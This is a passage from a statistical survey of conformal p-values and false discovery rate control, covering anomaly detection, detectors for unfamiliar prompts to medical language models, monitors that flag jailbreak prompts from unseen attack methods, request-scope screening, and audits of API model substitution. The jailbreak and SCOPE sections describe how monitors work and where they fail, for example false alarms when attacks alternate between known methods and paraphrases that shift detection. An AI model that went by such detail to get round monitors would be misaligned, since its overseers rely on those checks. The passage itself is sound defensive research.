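P( R ≤ k − 1 | pᵢ ≤ tₖ ) ≥ P( R ≤ k − 1 | pᵢ ≤ tₖ₋₁ ),

and therefore

P( R = k | pᵢ ≤ tₖ ) ≤ P( R ≤ k | pᵢ ≤ tₖ ) − P( R ≤ k − 1 | pᵢ ≤ tₖ₋₁ ).

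When we add these bounds over k, each subtracted term cancels the one before it, and the total is at most 1. Each in-distribution input therefore contributes at most α/m. If m₀ of the m inputs are in-distribution, the FDR is at most αm₀/m.

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH controls the FDR under PRDS, and Bates and colleagues proved that rank p-values have this property. Intuitively, a large p-value for one in-distribution input suggests that the reference scores are high, which makes the other p-values larger too. The proof assumes that scores have no ties and that in-distribution inputs are independent of one another and of the reference data. The OOD inputs may depend on one another, as records from a single coordinated attack would.

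The bound αm₀/m is stricter than the user asked for when many inputs are OOD. John Storey's correction estimates the in-distribution share of the batch from the large p-values, which come mostly from in-distribution inputs:

estimated share = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / ( m(1 − λ) ).

It then runs BH at level α divided by this estimate. In the batch of ten with λ = 0.5, two p-values are above λ, so the estimate is 3/5 and the level rises from 10% to 16.7%. The sixth threshold becomes 0.10, so the procedure also flags the input with a p-value of 0.08.

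Bates and colleagues proved that Storey's correction controls the FDR for rank p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). PRDS alone does not justify the correction, so they used the fact that these p-values cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

Both guarantees hold on average over reference sets. In Bates and colleagues' tests on real data, with a target of 20%, the average FDR was between 18.7% and 20.2% on the credit card, network intrusion, mammography, digits and shuttle datasets. It was 2.5% on ALOI and 9.9% on Cover, but the procedure detected almost none of the outliers in those two datasets, and FDR is zero when nothing is flagged.

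### How many inputs must qualify together

The smallest attainable p-value, 1/(n + 1), limits BH more severely than it limits a single test. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that BH can flag exactly k inputs only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m.

With 1,000 reference examples, a batch of 1,000 and a target FDR of 10%, k must be at least 10. If the batch contains ten anomalies that all score higher than every reference example, each gets a p-value of 1/1,001. This is just below the tenth BH threshold, 0.001, so BH flags all ten.

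If the batch contains only five such anomalies, BH usually flags none of them, because it can do so only if enough ordinary inputs also get very small p-values. The simplest way for this to happen is for five ordinary inputs to score higher than the whole reference set. The five highest of the 1,995 ordinary scores (995 in the batch and 1,000 in the reference set) must then all come from the batch. Each of the five has about an even chance of coming from the batch, so the probability is about (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%.

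Hennhöfer and Preisach's exact calculation also gives a maximum power of 0.031 for any detector. If the p-values were independent, the chance of five such coincidences would be about 0.4%. The shared reference set raises that chance, because a low maximum among the reference scores makes the coincidence more likely for every input. When BH finds the anomalies this way, at least half of the inputs it flags are ordinary.

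More reference data removes this limit, but the maximum power can jump when a single example is added. With 1,998 reference examples, the five anomalies can be flagged only if at least one ordinary input is flagged too, and the maximum power is 33%. With 1,999 examples, the anomalies can be flagged on their own, and the maximum is 100%. For this to be possible when anomalies make up a share π of the batch, n + 1 must be at least 1/(απ). At a target FDR of α = 10%, that requires 999 reference examples if 1% of inputs are anomalous and 9,999 if 0.1% are, regardless of batch size.

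BH's decision about an input also depends on the rest of the batch. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, with 2,500 reference examples, BH flagged a lone anomaly 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 but 44.7% in a batch of 250, although its score and p-value were the same in both. Replacing nine of the ordinary inputs in the larger batch with anomalies raised the figure to 69.9%. Users therefore have to define the batch before they see the p-values, because regrouping the inputs afterwards can change which ones BH flags, and the FDR guarantee no longer applies.

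### Detectors with the same AUROC and different power

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averages a detector's performance over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, but BH operates only at the lowest of these rates. If 5% of the batch is anomalous and the target FDR is 10%, the relevant false alarm rates are around 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

Hennhöfer and Preisach compare two simulated detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.9. The first gives most anomalies moderately high scores. The second gives more than half of them extreme scores but gives some of the others ordinary scores. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the first detects about 4% of anomalies and the second about 56%. With 1,000 reference examples, batches of 1,000 and 5% anomalies, the power of BH is 0.02% with the first detector and 49.5% with the second. It is 9.6% with a third detector, which has an AUROC of 0.8 but more extreme scores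 than the first.

A short calculation explains these differences. Let G(t) be the share of anomalies whose exact p-value is at most t. BH stops at a threshold t where the share of the batch at or below t is at least t/α, so in a large batch it needs

(1 − π)t + πG(t) ≥ t/α, or G(t)/t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π.

For α = 10% and π = 5%, the right-hand side is 181, so at some threshold anomalies must be at least 181 times as likely as ordinary inputs to meet it. For the first detector, this ratio never exceeds 9, so more reference data would not help. For the second, G(t) = t^(1/9), and the ratio reaches 181 at t ≈ 0.003, where the detector finds 52% of anomalies, close to the simulated power.

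### Results on eight datasets

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested the same limits on eight ADBench datasets with three standard anomaly detectors. Each batch had 100 inputs, five of them anomalies, and the target FDR was 10%. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC on each dataset. "Tail recall" is the share of anomalies that score above 99.5% of ordinary inputs.

| Dataset | AUROC | Tail recall | Power, n = 100 | Power, n = 250 | Power, n = 2,000 |
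|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 97.8% | 0.8% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 25.0% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Annthyroid | 0.939 | 25.2% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 12.1% |
| Mammography | 0.884 | 17.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 33.5% |
| Magic Gamma | 0.779 | 21.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| Campaign | 0.773 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

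With 100 reference examples, even a perfect detector has a power of at most 2.6%. With 250, the maximum is 100%, but only the detectors on the shuttle dataset come near it, because they give nearly all anomalies extreme scores. Beyond 1,000 examples, power depends mainly on the score. Doubling the reference set from 1,000 to 2,000 examples changed power by at most 3.3 percentage points across all 24 combinations of dataset and detector, while changing the detector on PageBlocks raised power from 3.2% to 25.0%.

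AUROC was a poor guide for choosing a detector. Its rank correlation with power was 0.43, compared with 0.92 for tail recall. The best detector on Pendigits had a much higher AUROC than the best on Satellite but about an eighth of the power. However, measuring tail recall requires labelled anomalies, and future anomalies may not resemble them. The figures may also overstate how well anomaly detection works in general, since Hennhöfer and Preisach chose datasets on which the detectors had at least some power.

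### Ways to gain power

If OOD inputs often arrive together, a user can test groups instead of single inputs. Bates and colleagues combined p-values in groups of ten with Fisher's method, then applied BH with Storey's correction to the groups. Nine in ten groups had no outliers, and in the rest, half of the inputs were outliers. On the digits data, group testing found 96.8% of the groups containing outliers at a target FDR of 10%, while testing inputs one by one found 41.7% of the outliers at a target of 20%. On the mammography data, the figures were 59.9% and 17.6%. The two tasks differ because a user who tests groups must still search each flagged group for its outliers.

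Randomized p-values can fall below 1/(n + 1), but the benefit is limited. In the batch of 1,000 with five perfectly separated anomalies, the fifth BH threshold is 0.0005, and each anomaly's randomized p-value is at or below that threshold only about half the time.

**Resampled reference scores.** Splitting 1,000 in-distribution examples equally between training and reference leaves 500 reference scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501. Ten-fold cross-validation fits the detector ten times, each time on 900 examples, and scores the 100 left out. Every example then has a score from a model that did not train on it, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/1,001. Leave-one-out methods omit one example at a time, and bootstrap methods fit each model to a random sample drawn with replacement.

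Hennhöfer and Preisach applied these methods to anomaly detection in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024). The reference scores come from several models, so they are no longer exactly symmetric with the new score, and the exact guarantee no longer holds. Versions that score new inputs with one final model also assume that the model is stable, meaning leaving out a few training examples hardly changes its scores.

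A user who has labelled examples of past outliers can use them to choose or train a detector. A 2024 method by Ziyi Liang, Matteo Sesia and Wenguang Sun uses such outliers both to select a detector and to weight the p-values, while still controlling the FDR. It gains power only if the past outliers resemble the new ones.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) tested this in a simulation where half of the labelled outliers came from a different distribution than the outliers in the batch. When the difference was small, the labels increased power. As the difference grew, the power of Liang and colleagues' method fell below that of ordinary unweighted p-values.

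**Side information.** The time or place of an input may indicate how likely it is to be an outlier. Sun and colleagues use this information by giving each test input a partner, an in-distribution example from a separate "mirror" set as large as the batch. They compute rank p-values for both and divide both by the same weight, which is larger where outliers are more likely. If the test input is in-distribution, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller result. The pairs in which the partner has the smaller result therefore indicate how many false alarms to expect. At a threshold t, the estimated share of false alarms is

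The ratio at threshold t is (1 + number of pairs where the partner is smaller and at most t) / (number of pairs where the test input is smaller and at most t).

The procedure picks the largest t at which this estimate is at most α, and flags the test inputs counted in the denominator. The numerator is never below 1, so with a 5% target the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 20, which makes it unsuitable for finding a handful of outliers. The user may learn the weights from the batch itself, as long as swapping a test input with its partner would not change the weights.

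Sun and colleagues tried this on network traffic records with attacks concentrated in certain hours. The batches contained 1,000 attacks among 8,000 to 26,000 ordinary records. Using each record's hour increased the number of attacks found at a target FDR of 5%, especially in the larger batches. The gain requires a lot of clean data. For the largest batches, the mirror set used 27,000 of the 30,000 available in-distribution records and left 1,500 for the reference set. The guarantee also assumes that ordinary traffic has the same distribution at every hour, so that only the frequency of attacks varies.

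**Conformal e-values.** An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 for an in-distribution input, so a large e-value is evidence that the input is OOD. e-BH, the counterpart of BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the k inputs with the largest e-values. If it flags R inputs, each has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/m. An in-distribution input therefore contributes at most α/m to the FDR. This holds however the e-values depend on one another.

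An average of e-values is also an e-value. In 2023, Bashari and colleagues used this property to average e-values over many random splits of the data into training and reference parts, so that the decision depends less on any one split. The method has no fixed smallest p-value, but it still requires strong evidence. Flagging ten inputs in a batch of 1,000 at a target FDR of 10% requires all ten to have e-values of at least 1,000.

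### Current software

The Python library nonconform, which Hennhöfer and colleagues described in 2026, implements the simple split, the resampling methods, BH, reference-conditional adjustments and weighting for shifted data. It works with detectors from scikit-learn and PyOD, and can add p-values to a detector that is already trained. In an example on the shuttle data with 1,000 reference examples and a target FDR of 20%, 18% of the flagged inputs were ordinary and the power was 99%.

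One option is to replace the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the reference scores, which allows p-values below 1/(n + 1) but loses the finite-sample guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that some PyOD detectors, including ECOD and COPOD, do not have a fixed scoring function after training, so p-values from these detectors are not valid and the FDR guarantee does not apply.

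## Flagging unfamiliar prompts to language models

Developers often adapt a language model to one field by training it further on that field's texts. The model will still answer questions from other fields, often badly. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gives two medical examples. MentaLLaMA, which looks for signs of mental illness in social media posts, tends to connect unrelated questions to mental health. EYE-LLaMA answers questions about eye medicine, and its answers to unrelated questions are mostly made up.

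Gupta and colleagues flag unfamiliar prompts with the +1 p-value, but they compute three p-values for each prompt and must combine them. A 2026 detector looks for new kinds of attack prompts by comparing a stream of prompts with several reference sets. The rank argument covers only one input and one reference set, so controlling false alarms in either detector requires further reasoning.

### Switching off neurons until the answer changes

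The medical detector relies on a hypothesis: a specialised model spreads its knowledge of its own field over many neurons, so its answers there should survive the loss of a few. To score a prompt in one layer, the method first lets the model answer normally. It lists the 30 neurons in that layer that were most active at the answer's last token (a word or part of a word), and switches them off five at a time. After each step the model answers again, and a second language model, from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, judges whether the meaning has changed. If the answer changes once i of the layer's N neurons are off, the score is

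s = 1 − i/N.

A high score means switching off a few neurons was enough. Gupta and colleagues do this separately in layers 7, 15 and 22, which they chose to represent early, middle and late stages of processing. Each layer gives its own +1 p-value, with in-domain prompts as the reference set.

Each of these p-values is valid on its own by the rank argument. This holds even if the second model judges changes of meaning badly, as long as it treats reference prompts and new prompts the same way.

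The method is slow because one prompt can require 18 extra answers, six for each layer. The score can take only six values, so ties are common, and adding reference prompts does not remove them. In a test of layer 15 on EYE-LLaMA's own kind of questions, 59% of answers changed within 10 neurons and 78% within 30. Among the prompts whose answers changed, one whose answer changed at the tenth neuron therefore gets a p-value of about 0.76. An answer can get a small p-value only if it changes at the first step and such early changes are rare among the reference prompts.

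### Merging p-values without assuming independence

The three p-values come from the same prompt and the same model, so they are dependent in an unknown way. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) shows how to merge p-values whatever their dependence.

The plain average of p-values from different layers is not a valid p-value. Suppose one layer's p-value is uniform, and a second layer's equals 5% minus the first when the first is below 5%, and equals the first otherwise. Both p-values are then uniform, but their average is exactly 2.5% in 5% of cases, so a test at the 2.5% level has twice the permitted false alarm rate.

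Twice the average of the layers' p-values is always a valid p-value. To see why, let h(p) = 2 − 2p/α for p below α, and 0 for larger p. Because h is convex, its average over the layers is at least h of the average p-value, which is at least 1 when the average p-value is at most α/2. The expected value of h is α for a uniform p-value (the area of a triangle with base α and height 2) and at most α for any other valid p-value. The average of h is therefore nonnegative with an expected value of at most α, so it reaches 1 with probability at most α. This means the doubled average is at most α with probability at most α.

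Other kinds of average need other constants. Suppose a prompt gets p-values of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20 from the three layers. The table shows four ways to merge them. For each, it gives the constant from Gupta and colleagues and the smallest constant that is valid for three p-values, however they depend on each other. The last column uses the valid constant.

| Merging rule | Before scaling | Constant given | Smallest valid constant | Merged p-value |
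|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Bonferroni) | 0.030 | 3 | 3 | 0.090 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.062 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 2.75 | 0.170 |
| Geometric mean | 0.084 | e = 2.72 | 2.52 | 0.213 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.110 | 2 | 2 | 0.220 |

At the 10% level, only the Bonferroni version flags this prompt. The harmonic mean would also flag it with the constant ln 3, which gives 0.068, but that constant is too small. Vovk and Wang derive ln K only as a limit for a very large number K of p-values. For three p-values, the valid constant is 2.5 times ln 3, so using ln 3 in a nominal 5% test could produce a false alarm rate of up to 12.5%. Even with 400 p-values, the valid constant is still about 1.5 times ln K. A simple safe choice for three or more p-values is e ln K, or 2.99 for three. (The table of harmonic constants in Vovk and Wang's paper lists them divided by ln K, although its heading omits this.) Chen,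 Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the harmonic mean needs a multiplier even when the p-values are independent, and that no fixed multiplier works for every K.

A more basic problem is that the final steps of the algorithm printed in *Polysemantic Dropout* compare the average with the alarm level without applying the constants defined in the text. Implemented as printed, a 5% test could have a false alarm rate of up to 10% with the arithmetic mean and up to 15% with the minimum.

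### Results for the two medical models

Gupta and colleagues tested both models on two collections of out-of-distribution questions. COVID-QA has open-ended questions about scientific articles on COVID-19, and MedMCQA has multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They removed the eye questions from MedMCQA before testing EYE-LLaMA. The table gives the AUROC of their p-value merged by arithmetic mean and of several simpler detectors.

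| Detector | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| p-value, layer 15 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| p-value, layer 22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote of the layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Merged p-value | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

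The merged p-value performed best in all four tests, though for MentaLLaMA it beat layer 7 alone by only 0.02. Bonferroni was the weakest of the four merging rules, scoring 0.67 and 0.79 for EYE-LLaMA. The missing constants do not affect these comparisons, because multiplying every p-value by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

The AUROCs in the first two rows of the table differ by 0.20 to 0.29, but they should be nearly the same. A p-value from a fixed reference set falls as the score rises, so it ranks prompts in the same order as the raw score, apart from ties. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may come from how they treat prompts whose answers never change, for which the score is undefined. Until the gap is explained, the comparison between merged and single-layer p-values is more informative than the comparison with raw scores.

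The score also depends on the form of a question. Gupta and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers change more easily than open ones. Multiple-choice questions made up 41% of the prompts whose answers changed within 10 neurons, but only 10% of those that needed more than 30. They suggest this helps explain the better results on MedMCQA. For EYE-LLaMA, a multiple-choice question about eyes may therefore score as more unfamiliar than an open one.

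Majority voting flags a prompt when at least two layers do. An older result by Rüger, which Vovk and Wang cite, limits its false alarm rate to at most 1.5 times the level of each layer's test, although Gupta and colleagues describe the method as having no guarantee.

### False alarms above the bound

Gupta and colleagues also measured false alarm rates at levels up to 50%. EYE-LLaMA's rate stayed below the chosen level throughout, but MentaLLaMA's exceeded it in some cases at the higher levels. The researchers attribute the excess to "statistical insignificance" in how the calibration data represent the training distribution.

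This explanation is weak. The guarantee requires only that reference and test prompts be exchangeable, and Gupta and colleagues ensured this by splitting one collection at random, with 20% for reference and 80% for testing. With a small reference set, the rate could be too high in one split, but it would be too low in others. The results are averages over five splits, and Gupta and colleagues report that they varied little from split to split.

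A missing factor of 2 would fit the pattern better. With the factor, a test at the 50% level flags a prompt only when its three p-values average at most 25%. That happens to 7% of in-domain prompts if the p-values are uniform and independent, and to 25% if they are identical, so only a gross failure would push the rate above 50%. Without the factor, the rate is already 50% in both cases, and any small disturbance can push it higher. At the 10% level, omitting the factor is much safer in practice, with a rate of 0.45% for independent p-values and 10% for identical ones. A program that omitted it could therefore exceed the bound at high levels while still meeting it at low ones.

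The undefined scores are another departure from the theory. On the reference prompts for EYE-LLaMA, 9% of answers in layer 7, 26% in layer 15 and 44% in layer 22 never changed. When a score is undefined, the method merges only the layers that have a p-value, so the list of p-values depends on the prompt, whereas the merging theorem assumes a fixed list. If no layer has a p-value, the method passes the prompt as in-domain, which happened to 3% of EYE-LLaMA's prompts.

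Giving every unchanged answer the lowest possible score would restore the guarantee. A prompt whose answer is unchanged in a layer would tie with the lowest-ranked reference prompts and get p = 1 there, and all three layers would always count. The arithmetic mean would then be a poor choice, because a single p-value of 1 keeps the merged value above 0.66. With Bonferroni, one very small p-value would still be enough to flag the prompt.

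### Adding scores before ranking them

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier detector for images and sounds, avoids merging p-values. It transforms an image at random, for example by rotating and rescaling it, and a network predicts which transformation was applied. The network was trained on this task with familiar images, so its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones. *iDECODe* adds up the errors over several random transformations and ranks the total among the totals for reference images. This gives only one p-value, so the rank argument applies directly and no constant is needed. Every image, including the reference images, needs fresh random transformations so that the totals remain exchangeable.

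With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images, using five transformations instead of one raised the AUROC from 92.9 to 95.7 for house numbers and from 72.6 to 78.0 for CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more like those in CIFAR-10. The average false detection rate stayed at or below the chosen level. The gains were smaller on sounds, where the average AUROC with 20 transformations was only 60.1, compared with 55.3 for a detector based on the classifier's confidence. In the image tests, raw scores and single p-values gave AUROCs within 0.01 points of each other, as the theory predicts and unlike the medical results.

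Gupta and colleagues could have done the same with their three layers. Any fixed rule that combines the layer scores into one number gives a valid score, and ranking that number gives a p-value that doesn't need to be multiplied by a constant. Merging p-values is more useful when different teams have computed them separately, or when the layer scores are on such different scales that adding them makes no sense.

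### Testing against several known sources

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give harmful help it would normally refuse. Developers tune their defences on known attack methods, but attackers invent new ones. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) try to detect when a stream of attack prompts comes from a method the defender has not seen. They define a source as an attack method used against a particular model. They keep a reference set for each known source and compute one p-value per source for each prompt.

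The null hypothesis is that the stream comes from one of the known sources, so the detector should raise an alarm only when none of them fits. Bonferroni instead raises an alarm as soon as any one p-value is small enough. That is right for the three layers of a medical model, where an in-domain prompt makes all three p-values valid, but not for known attack sources, where a prompt makes only the p-value for its own source valid.

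Suppose a prompt has p-values of 0.40, 0.001 and 0.002 against three known sources. The prompt fits the first source well, but the Bonferroni correction gives 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 and flags it as unfamiliar. The correction would flag almost any prompt from a known attack, because the attacks differ from one another.

The valid choice is the largest p-value, here 0.40, and it needs no constant. If the prompt comes from source j, p_j is α or less with probability at most α, and the same holds for the largest p-value because it is never smaller than p_j. This choice reduces power, since the test misses a new attack that resembles even one of the known ones.

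### Persist-3

Qian and colleagues' main detector, Persist-3, collects evidence over several prompts. It reads the hidden representation of each prompt, the list of numbers that encodes the prompt inside the model under attack, before the model's response goes out. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces this list to at most 32 numbers, z. For each source k, the detector has estimated the mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k of z from training prompts, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

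s_k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

This is the squared distance from the centre of source k, relative to the source's spread in each direction. The +1 formula turns it into a p-value, p_k, using held-out prompts from that source.

For each source, the detector then averages −ln p_k over the last 10 prompts. It takes the smallest average, which belongs to the source that best matches the recent prompts. If this average is at or above a threshold τ three times in a row, the detector raises an alarm.

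In the main experiment the threshold τ was 2.556, so prompts were flagged only if the geometric mean of the last ten p-values was at most 0.078 against every known source. For prompts from a known source, −ln p averages about 1 against that source. If ten p-values were independent and uniform, the average of −ln p would reach 2.556 about once in 6,500 windows.

Averaging before taking the minimum means that a single source must fit the whole window. This increases power, but it can cause a false alarm when an attacker switches between two known methods. Suppose a window has five prompts from each, and −ln p is 1 for a prompt's own source and 4.5 for the other. The average is then 2.75 against both sources, which is above the threshold even though every prompt fits a known source. The effect is temporary, because three overlapping windows of ten prompts cover 12 prompts, so the old source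 has no influence once 12 prompts from the new one have arrived.

Requiring three crossings also improves detection, because it filters out brief excursions and allows a lower threshold. On short streams with the same limits on validation alarms, Persist-3 detected 46.7% of new sources, compared with 20.7% for a version that required only one crossing.

### Detecting attacks held out from the reference data

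The experiments used eleven attack methods against four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues held out one method at a time and built streams of 1,000 prompts that switched from a known source to the held-out one halfway through. Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of streams, and SR-DKW, a cumulative alternative, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. When the stream switched between known sources, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 0.6% of streams and SR-DKW in 0.3%.

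SR-DKW takes the largest p-value over the known sources at each prompt and adds the DKW margin, a constant allowance for an unlucky reference set. It then updates a running total R:

new R = (1 + old R) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p)), with λ between 0 and 1

A p-value below one half makes the second factor larger than 1, so weak evidence can build up over hundreds of prompts. Restricting SR-DKW to the last 10 prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from using a longer history of prompts. But prompts from an earlier source keep influencing its total after the source changes.

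Some attacks were much easier to detect than others. For each held-out attack method, Qian and colleagues measured how far the average evidence against the best-fitting known source exceeded the threshold. Across the eleven methods, this margin correlated at 0.98 with Persist-3's detection rate. No detector that uses only these p-values can detect an attack that gives the same distribution of p-values as a known one.

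They also replayed recorded streams through MTK and Prompt Guard 2, two existing filters that judge prompts one at a time. They escalated every prompt after an alarm, for instance to stricter review. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each combination intercepted.

| Filter | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

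The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points depend on the assumption that escalation always prevents the harmful response. They are also weak evidence of the alarm's quality, because escalating more prompts can only raise the share intercepted, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. Each 100 extra escalations intercepted 5.3 to 7.7 successful attacks. Successful attacks made up 5.9% of all prompts in these streams, so escalating prompts at random might have done about as well. Persist-3 measures whether a prompt's source is new, and a new source is not necessarily more dangerous. All the streams consisted of attack prompts, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary users would trigger an alarm.

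### What is proved about Persist-3 and what is tuned

The rank argument proves that p_k is valid for one new prompt from source k, on average over reference sets, but the proof does not extend to an average over ten prompts that share a reference set.

Qian and colleagues bound the false alarm probability with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. They assume that prompts from one source are independent, and that τ is above the mean evidence for the particular reference set in use. The bound is loose. With 100 reference prompts per source, a mean of 1 and τ = 2.556, it guarantees only that the false alarm probability at any single moment is at most about 8%, which is too weak to be useful for a stream of 1,000 prompts.

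The low false alarm rates in the experiments therefore come from tuning. Qian and colleagues chose the threshold on validation streams from known sources, allowing alarms in at most 1% of single-source streams and 5% of streams that switched between known sources. A tuned threshold reliably limits false alarms only on streams like those used to tune it. In a follow-up with fixed thresholds, lengthening single-source streams from 40 prompts to 1,000 raised SR-DKW's false alarm rate from zero to 14.8%, and Persist-3's from 0.05% to 1.0%. Persist-3 also raised a false alarm on 61% of streams that alternated between known sources every five prompts.

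Accumulating p-values also magnifies the effect of chance variation in the reference set. Qian and colleagues tried a statistic that multiplies the factors 1 + λ(1 − 2p) over a whole stream. If p is valid for the particular reference set used, each factor averages at most 1, and the product should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of streams. With ordinary p-values, it raised one in 18.4%, because an unlucky reference set biases every factor in the same direction, as it does with Fisher's method. Adding the DKW margin to each p-value stopped the false alarms, and this version has a proven false-alarm bound of 10%, which includes the chance of a bad reference set. But it was very conservative, and the proof does not cover SR-DKW, which uses a different cumulative statistic.

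### Accumulating rejections with SCOPE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a similar product for a single reference set. Their system screens requests to a specialised service, such as a shopping assistant that should not give medical advice. A linear classifier reads one of the language model's hidden layers, and a threshold based on n in-scope reference prompts decides which requests to reject. The rate of false rejections should be at most

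b = ε + 1/(n + 1),

where ε is the target, 5% in the main experiments. Reading the score takes little time: it added 1.5% to the time of one pass through the model, and the service can reject a request before generating any answer.

To test whether a stream as a whole is out of scope, SCOPE starts with an evidence value of 1. It multiplies this value by 0.30/b after each rejection and by 0.70/(1 − b) after each acceptance. If each in-scope request has at most probability b of being rejected, whatever came before it, the expected evidence for an in-scope stream never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the evidence then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often an operator checks it.

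With a large reference set, each rejection multiplies the evidence by about 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74, so three rejections in a row are enough to reach 100. Over a long stream, the evidence grows only if the service rejects more than about 15% of requests. Above that rate, the stream test is much more sensitive than the individual rejections suggest. In one test, the service covered 38 kinds of banking request and the streams contained 39 other kinds. The linear classifier rejected 4% of these requests, and 1% of streams reached 100. A distance-based score on the same layer rejected 18% of the requests, and 76% of streams reached 100.

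The weak point is again the step from one prompt to a stream. The 1% limit requires a rejection rate of at most b for the reference set in use, but the rank argument bounds only the average rate over reference sets. With 100 reference prompts and ε = 5%, b is about 6%, and by the binomial formula about 28% of reference sets have a true rate above b. For those sets the limit no longer holds. In SCOPE's test on in-scope film reviews with the linear classifier, the product reached 100 in 2% of streams, though the excess over 1% could be chance. A reference-conditional cutoff would fix the problem but reduce power somewhat.

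Li and colleagues also tested 500 paraphrases of banking requests that the service does support. The distance-based score rejected essentially all of them, while the linear classifier rejected 13%. The paraphrases were unusual, since the rewording had changed the distribution of the hidden representations, but rejecting them would turn away customers who phrased a familiar request in that style. Persist-3 uses a distance of the same kind, so it might flag a known attack in new wording as a new source.

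## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Customers who use a language model through an API, a paid service that takes a prompt and returns text, cannot see which model wrote the text. A provider can therefore save money by answering with a cheaper model. It can also quantize the model it advertises, storing the weights with fewer bits (such as 4 or 8 instead of 16), which cuts costs and slightly changes the model's answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) linked 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models to 187 research papers that used them. At the three resellers tested, Gemini-2.5-flash got about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% through the official API.

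An auditor can test the null hypothesis that the API's outputs follow the distribution of the named model. If its weights are public, the auditor can run the model and generate as many reference outputs as needed. The auditor can then compute a single statistic from the whole batch of API outputs and compare it with the same statistic from batches generated by the named model. Alternatively, the auditor can rank each API output among fresh outputs from the named model and test whether the ranks are uniform.

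### Simulating whole batches

Let T be a statistic that is larger when a batch of outputs fits the claimed model less well. The auditor computes T for the API's batch, simulates M batches of the same size from the claimed model, and computes T for each of those:

p = (1 + number of simulated batches with T at least as large) / (M + 1)

The batch takes the place of the single input in the earlier argument, so p is valid for any M and any statistic.

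Physicists use this formula to check generative models that imitate collider simulations. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier trained to separate the data under test from a large reference sample. T estimates how much better the classifier's version of the distribution explains the data than the reference distribution does. Training the classifier on the same data it judges would bias an ordinary comparison. It does not bias this test, because the same training is repeated from scratch for every simulated batch, which physicists call a "toy".

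Cappelli and colleagues often got p-values too small to estimate by simulation. For one model, trained on 100,000 points from a four-dimensional distribution, the result was 9.9 standard deviations from expectation. The +1 formula would need about 4 × 10²² toys to give a p-value that small. They therefore fit a chi-squared curve to the toys and read the p-value from its tail. The curve matched the toys in every case they checked, but they do not yet know why, so these p-values lack the +1 formula's guarantee.

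The result also depends on batch size, so a generative model can pass just because the batch was small. A better model, trained on 500,000 points, was 0.4 standard deviations from expectation in a test of 5,000 outputs and 5.9 in a test of 40,000.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, brought this design to language-model APIs. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of responses to the same prompts:

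MMD = average similarity within the API's set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

They measure similarity by counting the positions at which two responses have the same character or token. This measure works well with small samples but cannot detect every difference. Suppose one model answers "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and another answers "AB" or "BA" with equal probability. Each position is A half the time in both models, so the population MMD is zero. *AgentProv* (2026) audits which software tools a model chooses to call. There are only a few options, so it can use exact matches instead and, with enough samples, detect any difference in the choices.

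With an average of ten responses per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77% against quantized and watermarked models. Its power was 100% for a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but only 12% for a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B.

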